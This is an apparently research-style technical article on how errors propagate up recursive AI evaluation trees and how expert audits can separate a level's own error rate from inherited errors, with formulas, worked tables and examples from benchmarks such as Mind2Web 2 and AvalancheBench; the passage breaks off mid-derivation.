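# Finding the failing level when errors propagate up a recursive evaluation tree

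## Recursive evaluation and what an expert audit measures

Recursive evaluation is a way of judging work that is too large or too technical for one person to judge as a whole. The evaluator, usually a language model and sometimes a person with a model's help, splits the judgment into smaller ones, splits those again where they are still too hard, and combines the answers step by step into an overall verdict. These judgments form a tree, and a mistake near the bottom can make every verdict above it wrong. Finding many wrong verdicts near the top is therefore not enough to locate the fault. In an expert audit, a trusted expert checks individual judgments in the tree. Such audits can locate the fault if the auditors are careful about what they count.

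The methods for finding the failing level come from software debugging, industrial quality control and statistics. No published study appears to have adapted them to expert audits of a recursive evaluator. The limited evidence on language models comes from related systems, such as programs that summarise books or grade the answers of search agents.

### From one judgment to a tree

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) gives the best-known version of the idea in AI research. It starts from reward modeling, in which a model learns from a user's feedback to score an agent's behaviour, and the agent trains to earn high scores. This works only when the user can tell a good outcome from a bad one, which most users cannot do for machine code, a corporate network or a new gene in an ecosystem.

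Leike and colleagues proposed applying reward modeling to its own evaluation step, which they called recursive reward modeling. A first agent learns a simple task from the user's unaided feedback. That agent then helps the user evaluate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. For example, if an agent writes fantasy novels, reading every draft would take the user far too long. Helper agents therefore summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop, and the user scores the book using their reports. Each helper has a narrower and easier job than the novelist, and learned it from the same kind of feedback. Leike and colleagues left open whether a narrower agent's mistakes might cause larger mistakes in the next agent, or whether good training might dampen them.

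Three years later, a team at OpenAI tried the scheme on real books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). They cut each book into an average of about 200 passages. A model summarised every passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of ten to thirteen, and continued upward until one summary covered the book. Raters who had read the books gave the full-book summaries clearly lower marks than any single step in the tree received. Wu and colleagues attributed the gap to mistakes accumulating from every depth of the tree. However, the marks are not directly comparable, because raters judged a single step only against the text it had received. A faithful summary of a bad summary therefore earned a good mark, so every step could score well even when the book summary was poor.

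*Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the tree to evaluation itself. It is a benchmark of 130 long web-search tasks, such as choosing five pieces of furniture within a budget. The right answers can change as the websites change, so each task has a rubric tree instead of a fixed answer key. The tree's leaves are small yes-or-no checks, such as whether a cited page supports a stated price, and a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini) scores each one 0 or 1. The average tree has 50 nodes, and the largest has 603.

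Above the leaves no model judges anything. A fixed formula computes each parent's score from the scores of its children, which come in two kinds: critical children, whose failure fails the parent outright, and non-critical ones, which earn partial credit. Write K(v) for the critical children of a node v and N(v) for the others. The score s(v) is then

$$
s(v)=\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if some } u\in K(v) \text{ has } s(u)<1,\\[2pt]
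\dfrac{1}{|N(v)|}\displaystyle\sum_{u\in N(v)} s(u) & \text{if every } u\in K(v) \text{ has } s(u)=1 \text{ and } |N(v)|>0,\\[2pt]
1 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

In the furniture task, each of the five items is a non-critical node, and every requirement on the wardrobe is critical to the wardrobe node. If the model wrongly marks one wardrobe requirement as failed in an otherwise perfect answer, the formula sets the wardrobe's score to 0 and removes a fifth of the credit for the furniture. The budget is critical, so wrongly marking it as failed removes all the credit. The paper does not work through this case, but the arithmetic follows from the formula. The designers of this system therefore decide how far a leaf error travels, whereas in evaluators where a model also judges the parent nodes, this has to be measured.

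Besides saving labour, trees may recover detailed criteria that flat lists miss. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) finds signs of this by comparing rubrics that the same model wrote in both forms. *RubricAtlas* (2026) grades long research reports with a four-level tree that runs from broad dimensions down to single checkpoints.

### A report, its chapters and their claims

In an invented example, a consultant's report advises a city to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. Its four chapters cover cost, range, charging and emissions, and each rests on five claims. The evaluator first checks every claim against its source. It then uses each chapter's five claim verdicts to judge whether that chapter's conclusion holds, and the four chapter verdicts to judge whether the city can rely on the report, for a total of 25 judgments.

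The *depth* of a judgment is its distance from the top, or root, of the tree. The verdict on the report has depth 0, the chapter verdicts have depth 1 and the claim verdicts have depth 2, so "deeper" means nearer the leaves. The verdict on the range chapter is the *parent* of its five claim verdicts, which are its *children*. It is also a child of the verdict on the report.

Suppose the range chapter claims that a bus covers 300 kilometres on one charge in winter, but the cited test took place in summer. The evaluator overlooks the season and marks the claim as sound. Such errors are common enough in practice. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) lists several, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passing an answer that broke a rule to keep all information within 2019–2023 and DeepSeek V4 Pro accepting English output where the rubric required Chinese. In the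 bus case, the chapter's conclusion depends on the winter figure, so the evaluator wrongly passes the chapter and then, relying on the chapter, wrongly passes the report.

An expert audits all 25 judgments. An *expert audit* checks one judgment against the thing judged. For the range chapter, the expert asks whether the chapter holds up, not whether the verdict was reasonable given what the evaluator had concluded about the claims. The *raw disagreement rate* at a depth is the share of audited judgments there that the expert calls wrong, whatever the cause. In this tree it is 5% for the claims (1 of 20), 25% for the chapters (1 of 4) and 100% for the report (1 of 1). The final step did nothing wrong with the chapter verdicts it received, but anyone who saw only these rates would try to rebuild it.

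### New errors and inherited ones

The wrong verdicts on the range chapter and on the report are *inherited errors*, because correcting the claim verdict and rerunning the two later steps makes both right. A *new error* is a wrong judgment whose child judgments are all right, and the node where it occurs is a *source node*. For example, suppose the evaluator correctly marks all five claims in the emissions chapter as sound. The chapter concludes that the city's emissions will halve, but its claims cover only exhaust fumes and leave out the power stations that charge the buses. If the evaluator passes this chapter, it makes a new error at depth 1, and the chapter verdict is a source node. Leaves have no children, so every error at a leaf is new.

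Some new errors arise because nobody asked the relevant question. Leike and colleagues warned that the split into subtasks must be exhaustive, because an agent may do anything with an aspect that no helper assesses. If the cost chapter ignores battery replacement, the evaluator can judge all five of its claims correctly and still be wrong to pass the chapter. Wu and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which a novel builds up love or resentment through small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. These errors count as new at the parent, although they come from how the task was divided rather than how the evaluator weighed the answers.

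Two quantities separate the errors a level introduces from those it passes on from the level below. The *local error rate*, λ, is the probability that a judgment is wrong when all its child judgments are right. If the evaluator misjudges 4 of every 100 chapters whose claims it has judged correctly, λ at depth 1 is 4%. The *propagation probability*, ρ, is the probability that one wrong child judgment makes an otherwise sound parent judgment wrong. It can be well below 1, since many claims are marginal and a chapter's conclusion holds without them. It can also equal 1 by construction. In *Mind2Web 2*, a parent that deserved full marks always gets 0 when the model wrongly fails a critical leaf.

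At the deepest level, λ equals the raw disagreement rate. At higher levels, the two differ by an amount that depends on λ and ρ at each level and on how many children each judgment has, so an auditor cannot recover λ just by counting wrong verdicts. For example, a chapter may contain both a wrong claim verdict and a bad inference, and the auditor cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether the chapter verdict would still have been wrong if the claim verdict had been right. The auditor needs to control for errors in the children, for example by using only chapters whose claim verdicts have all passed a check, or by correcting the children and running the parent again.

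A *failing level* is a depth whose local error rate or propagation probability exceeds a stated baseline. Every level makes some mistakes, so the definition needs a baseline, which might be a tolerance that the operators agreed in advance or the rates of an earlier version of the evaluator. The chapter step, for example, can fail by making too many mistakes of its own or by too often accepting bad claim verdicts that a more careful reader would have caught.

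### Why the level matters

The right repair depends on which level failed. If the claim checks are at fault in the bus case, the evaluator may need the full text of each source, or a stronger model to read it. If the chapter step is at fault, those changes won't fix it, but a clearer instruction on when claims support a conclusion, or a different choice of claims to check, may help. If the final synthesis is at fault, the evaluator might need a fixed scoring rule in place of a model's overall impression.

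Some errors in recursive book summaries can be reliably fixed only at the lowest level. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model that summarised the passage had not seen the rest of the chapter and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. The higher levels worked only from summaries, so improving them could not reliably have corrected the mistake. Wu and colleagues also found that further training on the lowest level generally led to better-rated summaries one level up, though they did not measure the effect systematically. Training on the whole tree did no better than training on only its first small branch, and they could not determine why.

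Sometimes the fault to repair is in the rubric, before any judgment is made. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe rubrics whose criteria depend on one another, so that an agent loses points for one early mistake again under each later criterion. The error spreads between criteria rather than up a tree, but it inflates the count of failures in much the same way. They rewrote the rubrics, and they estimate, anecdotally, that better rubrics alone accounted for about half of their verifier's gain in agreement with human raters.

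Faults may start at different stages in different systems. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) traced research agents' false statements back to the earlier false statements they rested on. In the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the source errors fell in the first third of the work. Salesforce's open-source agent had fewer early source errors and a larger share of late errors. These agents work in chains of steps, not evaluation trees, and the links between errors come from automatic checks that can be wrong. Still, a developer who copied a repair from one of these agents to another could easily have worked on the wrong stage.

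Errors at the same level can have different causes, so knowing the level is only part of the diagnosis. When Gou and colleagues had a human evaluator check leaf verdicts from *Mind2Web 2*, they found seven real errors, all at the leaves. Three were misjudgments by the model. In the other four, the evidence was in a collapsed section of a web page that the retrieval software had not opened, so a better judge would not have prevented the errors.

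### The expert as the standard

All these definitions assume that the expert's verdict is correct, but the same audit shows how much expert mistakes can change the measured error rate. A human evaluator who knew the tasks well checked 720 leaf verdicts, covering two answers to each of 15 tasks, and disagreed with the model on 35 of them (4.9%). A developer of the judging software then reviewed those 35 cases with the evaluator, and they concluded that the human had been wrong in 27. Another case involved two sources that contradicted each other. The remaining seven put the error rate at about 1%. Even this figure is biased in the software's favor, because a developer of the system led the review and nobody re-examined the 685 verdicts on which the human and the model had agreed.

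Experts are even less reliable on harder material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports on their own subjects, and hid among them claims with known answers. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. The test was severe, since four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error. Accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which the specialists instead ruled on disputes, with access to a model's evidence for a different verdict. The models also improved from round to round, so the format does not explain all of the gain. Still, the result suggests that experts provide a better standard when they review a verdict and its reasons than when they check a claim from scratch.

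Expert mistakes distort an audit most when the evaluator is accurate. In the *Mind2Web 2* audit, 27 of the 35 disagreements were the human expert's mistakes, so counting every disagreement as an evaluator error would have made the leaves look about five times as error-prone as the review found them to be.

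## How errors travel upward and distort raw disagreement rates

In the bus report, one overlooked season made the final step look like the worst of the three. A short formula gives the size of this effect. It uses the local error rate and the propagation probability at each depth to compute the raw disagreement rates an audit would find on average.

### The recursion

Suppose every judgment above the leaves has b children, and let e_d be the raw disagreement rate at depth d. The children of a judgment at depth d are then wrong at rate e_{d+1}.

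Take one child. It is wrong with probability e_{d+1}, and a wrong child spoils its parent with probability ρ, so this child spoils the parent with probability ρe_{d+1} and leaves it unharmed with probability 1 − ρe_{d+1}. All b children leave the parent unharmed with probability (1 − ρe_{d+1})^b. The parent's own step is sound with probability 1 − λ_d. The parent is right only if its own step is sound and no child spoils it, which gives

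$$
e_d = 1-(1-\lambda_d)\,(1-\rho\, e_{d+1})^{b}.
$$

Starting from the leaves, where the raw rate equals λ, the formula gives the rate at each level from the rate one level deeper.

The derivation makes five assumptions:

1. All judgments at the same depth have the same λ, the same ρ and the same number of children.
2. Sibling judgments err independently of one another. (Siblings that share a model or a source often don't, and a later section deals with what happens then.)
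3. Each wrong child has its own separate chance ρ of spoiling the parent, however many of its siblings are also wrong.
4. The parent's own step fails equally often whether its children are right or wrong.
5. No error ever repairs another.

Real evaluators will violate most of these assumptions to some degree. For instance, a model that receives contradictory answers from its children might fail more often, or it might detect the contradiction and recheck.

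If each judgment has only one child (b = 1), the tree is a chain, and if every error also gets through (ρ = 1), the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − λ)^k after k stages. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) applies this formula to language models that check hospital discharge summaries one after another. For three judges that each err 15% of the time, the result is 39%, so the review concludes that roughly 4 in 10 summaries would contain an undetected evaluation error. It recommends using no more than three stages. However, 39% is the chance that at least one judge errs, which equals the chance of a wrong final verdict only if no later judge catches or ignores an earlier mistake. If half of the errors got through at each stage, the same chain would end in a wrong verdict 24% of the time.

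### A five-level example

A hypothetical tree with three children per judgment and leaves at depth 4 has 81 leaves and 121 judgments in all. Every judgment has a local error rate of 2%, and half of all child errors pass to the parent (ρ = 0.5). The raw disagreement rate climbs from 2% at the leaves to 22.1% at the root, even though no level is failing.

Now suppose the step at depth 3 breaks and its local error rate rises to 12%, while every other level stays at 2%. The table gives the raw rates with and without this fault, for ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2.

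| Depth | ρ = 0.5, no fault | ρ = 0.5, fault at depth 3 | ρ = 0.2, no fault | ρ = 0.2, fault at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (leaves) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 14.6% | 3.2% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 22.0% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 14.7% | 30.9% | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| 0 (root) | 22.1% | 40.7% | 4.5% | 6.3% |

With ρ = 0.5, the root has the highest raw disagreement rate whether or not depth 3 is broken. An operator who repaired the level with the highest rate would therefore rebuild the final synthesis in both cases, even though the fault is three levels down when depth 3 is broken and nothing needs repair when it isn't.

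Selecting the level with the largest jump from the level below finds this fault, because the rate rises by 12.6 points from depth 4 to depth 3 and by less than 10 points at every later step. But the rule also selects a level when nothing is wrong. In the faultless tree, the largest jump is at the root, so the rule selects the root. It misses moderate faults too. If the local error rate at depth 3 were 6%, three times the normal rate, the raw rates from depth 4 to the root would be 2.0%, 8.8%, 14.4%, 21.6% and 30.5%, and the largest jump would again be at the root.

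### Whether inherited errors grow or fade

The fault is easy to see in the two right-hand columns. The raw rate peaks at depth 3 and then falls. The difference comes from the product b·ρ.

When errors are rare, the chance that a parent inherits one is roughly b·ρ·e_{d+1}, so each extra percentage point of error among the children adds about b·ρ points to the parents' error rate. With three children and ρ = 0.5, b·ρ is 1.5. The fault adds 9.7 points to the raw rate at depth 3, 12.9 at depth 2, 16.2 at depth 1 and 18.7 at the root. The increase grows by less than a factor of 1.5 per level because a parent that inherits several errors is counted as wrong only once, and some of these parents would have been wrong anyway. With ρ = 0.2, b·ρ is 0.6, and the same fault adds 9.9 points at depth 3 but only 1.8 at the root.

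Extra errors always shrink on the way up when b·ρ is below 1, but when it is above 1 they grow until wrong verdicts are so common that there is little room for more. In a very deep faultless tree with a 2% local error rate, the raw rate would settle near 5% for b·ρ = 0.6 and near 77% for b·ρ = 1.5.

Inherited errors therefore fade in wide trees only if the propagation probability is very low. The bus report has five claims per chapter, so ρ would have to be below 0.2. Wu and colleagues' book summariser merged ten to thirteen summaries at a time, so the limit there is about 0.1 or lower.

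The raw peak can still mislead when the value is below 1. Even with ρ = 0.2, the faultless rates in the table rise gently toward the root, which can hide a mild fault. For example, raising the local error rate at depth 3 from 2% to 3% gives 4.2% at that depth, 4.4% and 4.6% at the next two levels up, and 4.7% at the root. A raw peak in the middle of a tree is decent evidence of a sizeable fault, but a healthy tree would also peak at the root.

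### When any failed child fails its parent

Some evaluators set ρ by a fixed rule. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym et al., 2026) describes a tool from the company Deepchecks that evaluates the record of an agent's work. The record is a tree of *spans*, each a unit of activity such as a call to a language model or a search tool. A language model scores the leaf spans on measures such as sound reasoning, and a span fails if it fails on any measure. By default, a parent also fails if any of its children fails, so a single failure spreads up to the root.

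If the agent did everything right but the checker wrongly fails one leaf, every span above that leaf also fails. If the invented tree used this rule and the checker wrongly failed 2% of the leaves, the raw disagreement rates from leaves to root would be 2.0%, 5.9%, 16.6%, 42.0% and 80.5%. All the errors above the leaves would come from the leaf checks, because no model judges anything at those higher levels.

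When the agent's work has real faults, though, a leaf that the checker fails by mistake makes no difference if another leaf under the same parent rightly fails, because the parent fails anyway. Missing a real fault also matters little if the checker catches another one under the same parent. TRAIL, the set of agent records on which Madvil and colleagues tested their tool, contains 841 marked errors in 148 records, an average of between five and six per record. A record with that many faults correctly fails at the root even if the checker misses most of them. Under this rule, the raw disagreement rate could be lower at the root than at the leaves, and an auditor could overlook a badly broken leaf checker.

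The same masking happens wherever several conditions must all hold. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) turns more than 24,000 Korean court judgments into trees of legal issues. In one of them, an insurer has to pay for a death only if the accident was sudden, fortuitous and external. If the accident was not external, a model that wrongly classifies it as not sudden will still correctly dismiss the claim. If all three conditions held, the same mistake would reverse the outcome.

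So ρ depends on the direction of the mistake and on the other facts of the case, and a single number averages over these differences. Madvil and colleagues' tool also offers softer rules, such as failing a parent only when the share of failed children exceeds a threshold, or only when all of them fail. The last rule suits backup routes, where one success is enough, and it reverses the pattern. A wrongly failed child doesn't change the parent's result if a sibling passes, but a single wrongly passed child is enough to pass a parent that should have failed. An auditor who records only "right" or "wrong" for each judgment loses the direction of the error, so it would make sense to record that too.

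Madvil and colleagues criticise their own default because one formatting slip fails an entire long record, even when the slip had no bearing on the reasoning. In this report's terms, such a failure is a new error at the parent, because the verdict on the slip is correct but the rule produces the wrong verdict on the record. A fixed rule can therefore have a high local error rate if experts disagree with it.

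### Errors that cancel

The recursion treats a parent with two errors as no better than a parent with one, but with yes-or-no verdicts, two errors can cancel. In the bus report, the evaluator might accept a range figure that is too high and also misread the longest route as longer than it is. The first mistake favours the range chapter and the second counts against it, so the chapter verdict may come out right by luck, in which case the expert counts it as correct.

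To get an upper limit on this effect, suppose that every error that gets through flips the parent's verdict, so that any even number of errors leaves it right. The recursion becomes

$$
e_d=\tfrac12\left[1-(1-2\lambda_d)(1-2\rho\, e_{d+1})^{b}\right].
$$

For the faultless tree with ρ = 0.5, this gives rates of 2.0%, 4.8%, 8.6%, 13.4% and 18.8%. With the 12% fault at depth 3, it gives 2.0%, 14.2%, 19.7%, 25.2% and 29.9%. The rates near the root are lower than before, but they still rise all the way to the root, so even with cancellation the highest raw rate does not identify the failing level.

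### One curve, many explanations

If an operator knew ρ, the raw rates would be enough to find the failing level. Solving the recursion for the local error rate gives

$$
\lambda_d = 1-\frac{1-e_d}{(1-\rho\, e_{d+1})^{b}}.
$$

The audit gives the raw rates and the tree's design gives b, but neither gives ρ, and the estimated local error rates depend heavily on it. In the faultless tree, the raw rates rise from 2.0% at the leaves to 22.1% at the root. An operator who uses the true value, ρ = 0.5, recovers a local error rate of 2% at every depth. An operator who guesses 0.3 gets 2.0%, 3.2%, 4.9%, 7.4% and 10.8% from the leaves to the root, and wrongly concludes that the evaluator gets steadily worse at combining judgments, with the final step about five times as error-prone as the leaves. An operator who assumes that errors don't propagate treats the raw rates as local error rates.

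Each of these readings fits the data perfectly, as does any constant ρ from 0 to about 0.54. Higher values fail because they would require a negative local error rate at the root. Auditing more judgments would not help, since the example's rates already have no sampling error. This is an identification problem, because the audit yields five numbers while the tree has five local error rates and at least one propagation probability. An operator could remove the problem by assuming that λ is the same at every depth, but that means assuming that no level makes more mistakes of its own than another.

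Because of this ambiguity, raw rates also don't show what repair a level needs. In the faultless tree, the raw rate rises from 9.0% at depth 2 to 14.7% at depth 1. Depth 1 might introduce few errors of its own but pass on half of the bad verdicts it receives, or it might pass on none and produce the full 14.7% through bad reasoning. The first problem would call for treating child verdicts more sceptically, and the second for weighing them better.

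Raw rates can still establish a fault in one situation. A parent is either wrong with all its children right, which happens at most λ_d of the time, or it has at least one wrong child, which happens at most b·e_{d+1} of the time. It follows that

$$
\lambda_d \;\ge\; e_d - b\,e_{d+1}.
$$

This bound holds for any ρ, even when errors are correlated. In the tree with the fault at depth 3, it gives 14.6% − 3 × 2.0% = 8.6%, so depth 3 must make many mistakes of its own. One level higher, the bound is 22.0% − 3 × 14.6%, which is negative and therefore uninformative. Raw rates can therefore reveal a fault just above a level with few errors, if the audit is large enough to measure both rates well. Anywhere else, the auditor needs to know which child verdicts were right. The next section describes how to use that information.

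### Inherited errors in data-analysis agents

The closest measurements come from benchmarks of AI agents that analyse data or file documents. These agents produce work rather than evaluate it, but their later results also depend on earlier ones.

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 68 long data-analysis tasks, with about 33 requests each and many requests building on earlier results. Accuracy was almost 47 points lower in the last tenth of a task than in the first. Later requests inherit errors, but they can also be harder in themselves, because more of them ask the agent to restore an earlier version of the analysis or combine several versions. The drop therefore does not measure the rate at which the agents get worse. Xu and colleagues class 52–69% of failures, depending on the model, as long-horizon errors, but that class includes both inherited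 errors and fresh mistakes in keeping track of the analysis, so the share does not isolate propagation.

*AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates original mistakes from inherited ones more carefully. The benchmark has 58 questions across three business tasks, on customer reviews, travel advertising and a software company's support documents. The agent gets all the questions of a task at once and writes a report. Kłeczek and colleagues mapped which questions legitimately build on which others. They then ran four agent systems three times each and, for every answer that got less than full marks, worked out whether the mistake began there or came from another answer. These 252 answers lost 843 points in total.

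Answers that failed because they reused another answer's result accounted for 29% of the lost points. Legitimate dependencies made up 28.5%, and the other 0.5% came from a single case in which an agent reused a result unrelated to the question. The errors that started these cascades accounted for 13.3% of the lost points, and errors that did not spread accounted for the other 57.8%. Each error that spread caused about two more answers to fail on average.

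In one run on the travel task, for example, an agent had to group advertising images by what they depicted. It sorted them with a fixed list of twelve labels that it had written after describing just one image, and it missed some of the groups. Four later answers, including ones on audiences, budgets and creative strategy, relied on the same groups and also failed. Someone counting only wrong answers would find five failures and might start by improving the agent's budgeting instead of its image grouping.

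Kłeczek and colleagues also report a quantity similar to ρ. In the travel and support tasks, between 29% and 64% of the questions whose marks depended on a wrong result failed because of it, depending on the agent system. In the customer-review task, 4 of 7 did. They found two reasons why the rest didn't. Some questions used only the correct part of the wrong result. In the support task, for example, several runs listed two spurious documentation gaps alongside the two real ones, but a later question asked only about the real ones. In other cases, the agent worked out what it needed afresh instead of reusing the wrong result.

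These percentages should not be used directly in the recursion. Each judgment in a tree has one parent, so an error can spoil at most one judgment at each higher level, but in these tasks one result may feed many answers, so an early mistake can spread in more ways. The marks also come from a panel of three language models whose accuracy Kłeczek and colleagues have not yet checked against human graders.

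Their figures suggest that a raw count does not much distort the order of the main causes, which stayed the same after they removed the inherited failures. The share of lost points caused by misread requirements rose from 51.5% to 56.3%, and the share caused by agents using keyword matching or similar shortcuts where they should have interpreted the content fell from 22.8% to 18.5%.

On the travel task, two agent systems built on the same model, GPT 5.6 Sol, lost 30% and 41% of the available points. The better system lost more points to isolated mistakes, 30% against 23%, but none of its errors spread.

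### Parent-level and leaf-level errors in a filing task

In *InfoOrgBench*, Ou, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured errors at two levels of a hierarchy. They asked agents to sort each of 150 collections of short text records into folders and subfolders. The records came from meeting summaries, discussions of software issues, and design proposals for Kubernetes, an open-source software project. The original sources supplied the correct hierarchy. For the design proposals, each subfolder should hold the excerpts from one proposal, and each folder the proposals of one group of developers.

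They scored the results by taking records three at a time and asking which two belong closest together. A *leaf-level* triple tests whether the agent put the right records in the same subfolder, and a *parent-level* triple tests whether the right records share a folder. The parent-level error rate was higher in all three kinds of collection, at 62% against 54% for meeting summaries, 60% against 32% for issue discussions and 13% against 1% for design proposals. (These are medians over the 21 to 25 agent systems with data for each level.)

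A single record in the wrong folder can break triples at both levels, so some parent-level errors may result from bad grouping further down. The raw parent-level rate counts these together with errors from proposals that the agent assembled correctly but filed under the wrong developers. A higher rate at the parent level therefore doesn't by itself show that agents are worse at arranging groups than at forming them. The size of the gap between levels also depends on the unit of counting. In one collection, an agent assembled all 12 proposals correctly but misfiled two of them, and those two decisions produced 891 wrong parent-level triples.

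Ou and colleagues also sorted the outputs by the level at which they had errors. For design proposals, 900 of the 1,250 outputs had no leaf-level errors, but 596 of those 900 (66%) still had errors at the parent level. Those errors cannot come from bad grouping, so they must start at the parent level. One likely reason is that the records never name the group of developers that owns a proposal, so the agent has to infer it from the content. Parent-level errors were more common, at 85%, among the 350 outputs with leaf-level errors, but this may only be because some collections were harder at both levels.

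For the other two kinds of collection, very few outputs qualify for the same check. Only 3 of 1,250 outputs for meeting summaries had a flawless leaf level, and none of the three had a parent-level error. For issue discussions, 22 of 1,050 outputs had a flawless leaf level, and 6 of those had parent-level errors. When nearly every output contains a leaf-level mistake, requiring the whole leaf level to be correct excludes nearly all the outputs, so an auditor has to condition on something smaller, such as the children of a single judgment.

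## Audits conditioned on verified child judgments

An auditor who wants to separate the local error rate from the propagation probability can handle a judgment's children in three ways. In a *filtering audit*, the expert checks the children first and keeps only the judgments whose children were all correct. In a *substitution audit*, the expert corrects the wrong children and has the evaluator judge the parent again. In an *input-relative audit*, the expert takes the children's reports as given and checks only whether the parent's verdict follows from them.

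### Keeping only judgments with sound children

To run a filtering audit of the chapter step in the bus report, the expert picks a chapter at random and checks the evaluator's five claim verdicts against their sources. If any verdict is wrong, the expert drops the chapter and picks another. If all five are right, the expert reads the chapter and decides whether the evaluator judged it correctly. The share of remaining chapters that the evaluator misjudged estimates λ, since none of those errors can come from a wrong claim verdict.

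Only the direct children need checking, because the parent step reads nothing deeper. If the parent reads a written report rather than just a verdict, though, the expert has to check the whole report. The evaluator could correctly pass the range chapter but repeat a wrong winter figure in its notes, and the final step might rely on that figure.

Filtering discards more data the closer the audit gets to the root. The table shows how much is discarded in the invented five-level tree, with the fault at depth 3 and ρ = 0.5, when the expert stops at the first wrong child.

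| Depth | Judgments with all children right | Expert checks per usable judgment | Trees needed for 100 usable judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 4.1 | about 4 |
| 2 | 62% | 5.1 | about 18 |
| 1 | 48% | 6.0 | about 70 |
| 0 (root) | 33% | 7.6 | about 300 |

Each tree has only one root, and two thirds of the roots have at least one wrong child, which leaves only a third usable. Without the fault at depth 3, 62% would be usable, so a fault deep in the tree makes every level above it harder to audit. Even with 100 usable roots, if 2 are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for λ runs from about 0.6% to 7%, which rules out a fault of 12% but not one of 5%.

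These counts give every check the same weight, although checks near the root usually take longer. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting data on whole-book summaries without lower-level summaries would cost more than 50 times as much per data point, because someone would have to read each book. Filtering also tends to keep the easier cases, as discussed in a later section.

### Correcting the children and rerunning the parent

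In a substitution audit, the expert checks all the child judgments and replaces the wrong ones. The evaluator then judges the parent again using the corrected set, and the expert checks the new verdict. The share of new verdicts that are wrong estimates λ for all judgments at that depth, including those that filtering would discard.

In the invented tree, this takes four checks per judgment at any depth above the leaves, and auditing 100 roots requires only 100 trees. The extra work is in correcting the wrong child judgments. A root in the faulty tree has 0.9 wrong children on average, and writing a correct assessment of a chapter takes more work than noticing a bad one.

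If replacing wrong child judgments with correct ones changes the parent's verdict from wrong to right, the wrong judgments probably caused the error. But language models sometimes give different answers to the same input, so some verdicts would change even without the substitution. The auditor should also rerun the parent with its original child judgments and compare the two sets of results.

The main weakness is that the parent step receives inputs it would not get in normal use. Wu and colleagues had a related problem because they trained their summariser on another model's summaries, but in use its inputs were its own summaries, which were always somewhat different. They describe this mismatch as more severe higher in the tree, though they did not measure it systematically. An expert's paragraph may differ even more from the parent step's usual inputs. λ will look too low if the paragraph's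 unusual clarity improves the parent step's output, and too high if its unfamiliar style causes errors. Rerunning the child step until it produces a correct report, or editing only the wrong sentence, can reduce the mismatch.

In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu and colleagues tried a cruder intervention that removed earlier results without replacing them. Partway through each data-analysis task, they cleared the code environment of an agent based on GPT-5.4. The agent kept the conversation history but had to rebuild its variables and intermediate results. Its later accuracy rose slightly on tasks where it did poorly or moderately well without a reset, and fell substantially on tasks where it did well without one. They concluded that a reset removes both errors and sound work.

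Some of this pattern may be due to chance. The tasks were grouped by the agent's accuracy on the same later requests without a reset, so a task that landed in the low group through bad luck would tend to improve on any second run. A substitution audit supplies correct results, which at least avoids losing sound work.

### Taking the children's reports as given

An input-relative audit needs only one check per judgment, and that check is often quick. To audit the final step of the bus evaluation, the expert reads the four chapter assessments and the overall verdict but not the consultant's report.

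Wu and colleagues used this design for every step of their book summaries, which were usually trees with four levels. Raters scored each step from 1 to 7. For the whole-book test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and scored the summaries against the book itself. These scores were lower than those for every step, although more than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred to judge each summary against the full stretch of the book it covered. Raters would then have used the lower-level summaries only as an aid, and could have returned to the original text when those summaries were confusing or contradictory. The researchers thought this might have reduced the build-up of errors. They chose the simpler design because their models could read only short texts, and because the alternative would have complicated their software and made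 the raters' task harder.

The simpler design measures something close to λ, but it differs in three ways that matter for an evaluator:

- It does not measure whether the parent catches bad reports. One evaluator might accept nine in ten wrong claim verdicts and another only one in ten, yet both could get the same score.
- It can miss gaps in how the task was divided, such as the missing question about battery replacement. The verdict on the cost chapter may follow perfectly from the five claim verdicts, even though the error counts toward λ.
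- It can penalise good behaviour. If the chapter step notices that the winter figure comes from a summer test and rejects the claim verdict, its conclusion no longer follows from the reports it received, and a strict expert would mark it wrong.

### Estimating λ and ρ together

Filtering can show that a level introduces more errors of its own, but not that it has stopped catching the errors it receives, because it discards every judgment with a wrong child. To detect both problems, the expert can check all the children and the parent, keep every judgment, and group the judgments by k, the number of wrong children each one has.

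Under the assumptions of the earlier recursion, a parent with k wrong children is right only if its own step is sound and none of the k errors spoils it. Therefore

$$
P(\text{wrong}\mid k)=1-(1-\lambda)(1-\rho)^k .
$$

For example, the expert might find errors in 4 of 100 judgments with no wrong children and in 30 of 60 judgments with one wrong child. The first group gives λ = 4%. The second gives 0.5 = 1 − 0.96 × (1 − ρ), so ρ is about 48%. This is slightly below 50% because some of those 60 parents would have been wrong even with no wrong child. With samples this small, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 2–10% for λ and 35–61% for ρ.

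Judgments with two or more wrong children test the formula. Taking logarithms gives

$$
\log P(\text{right}\mid k)=\log(1-\lambda)+k\log(1-\rho),
$$

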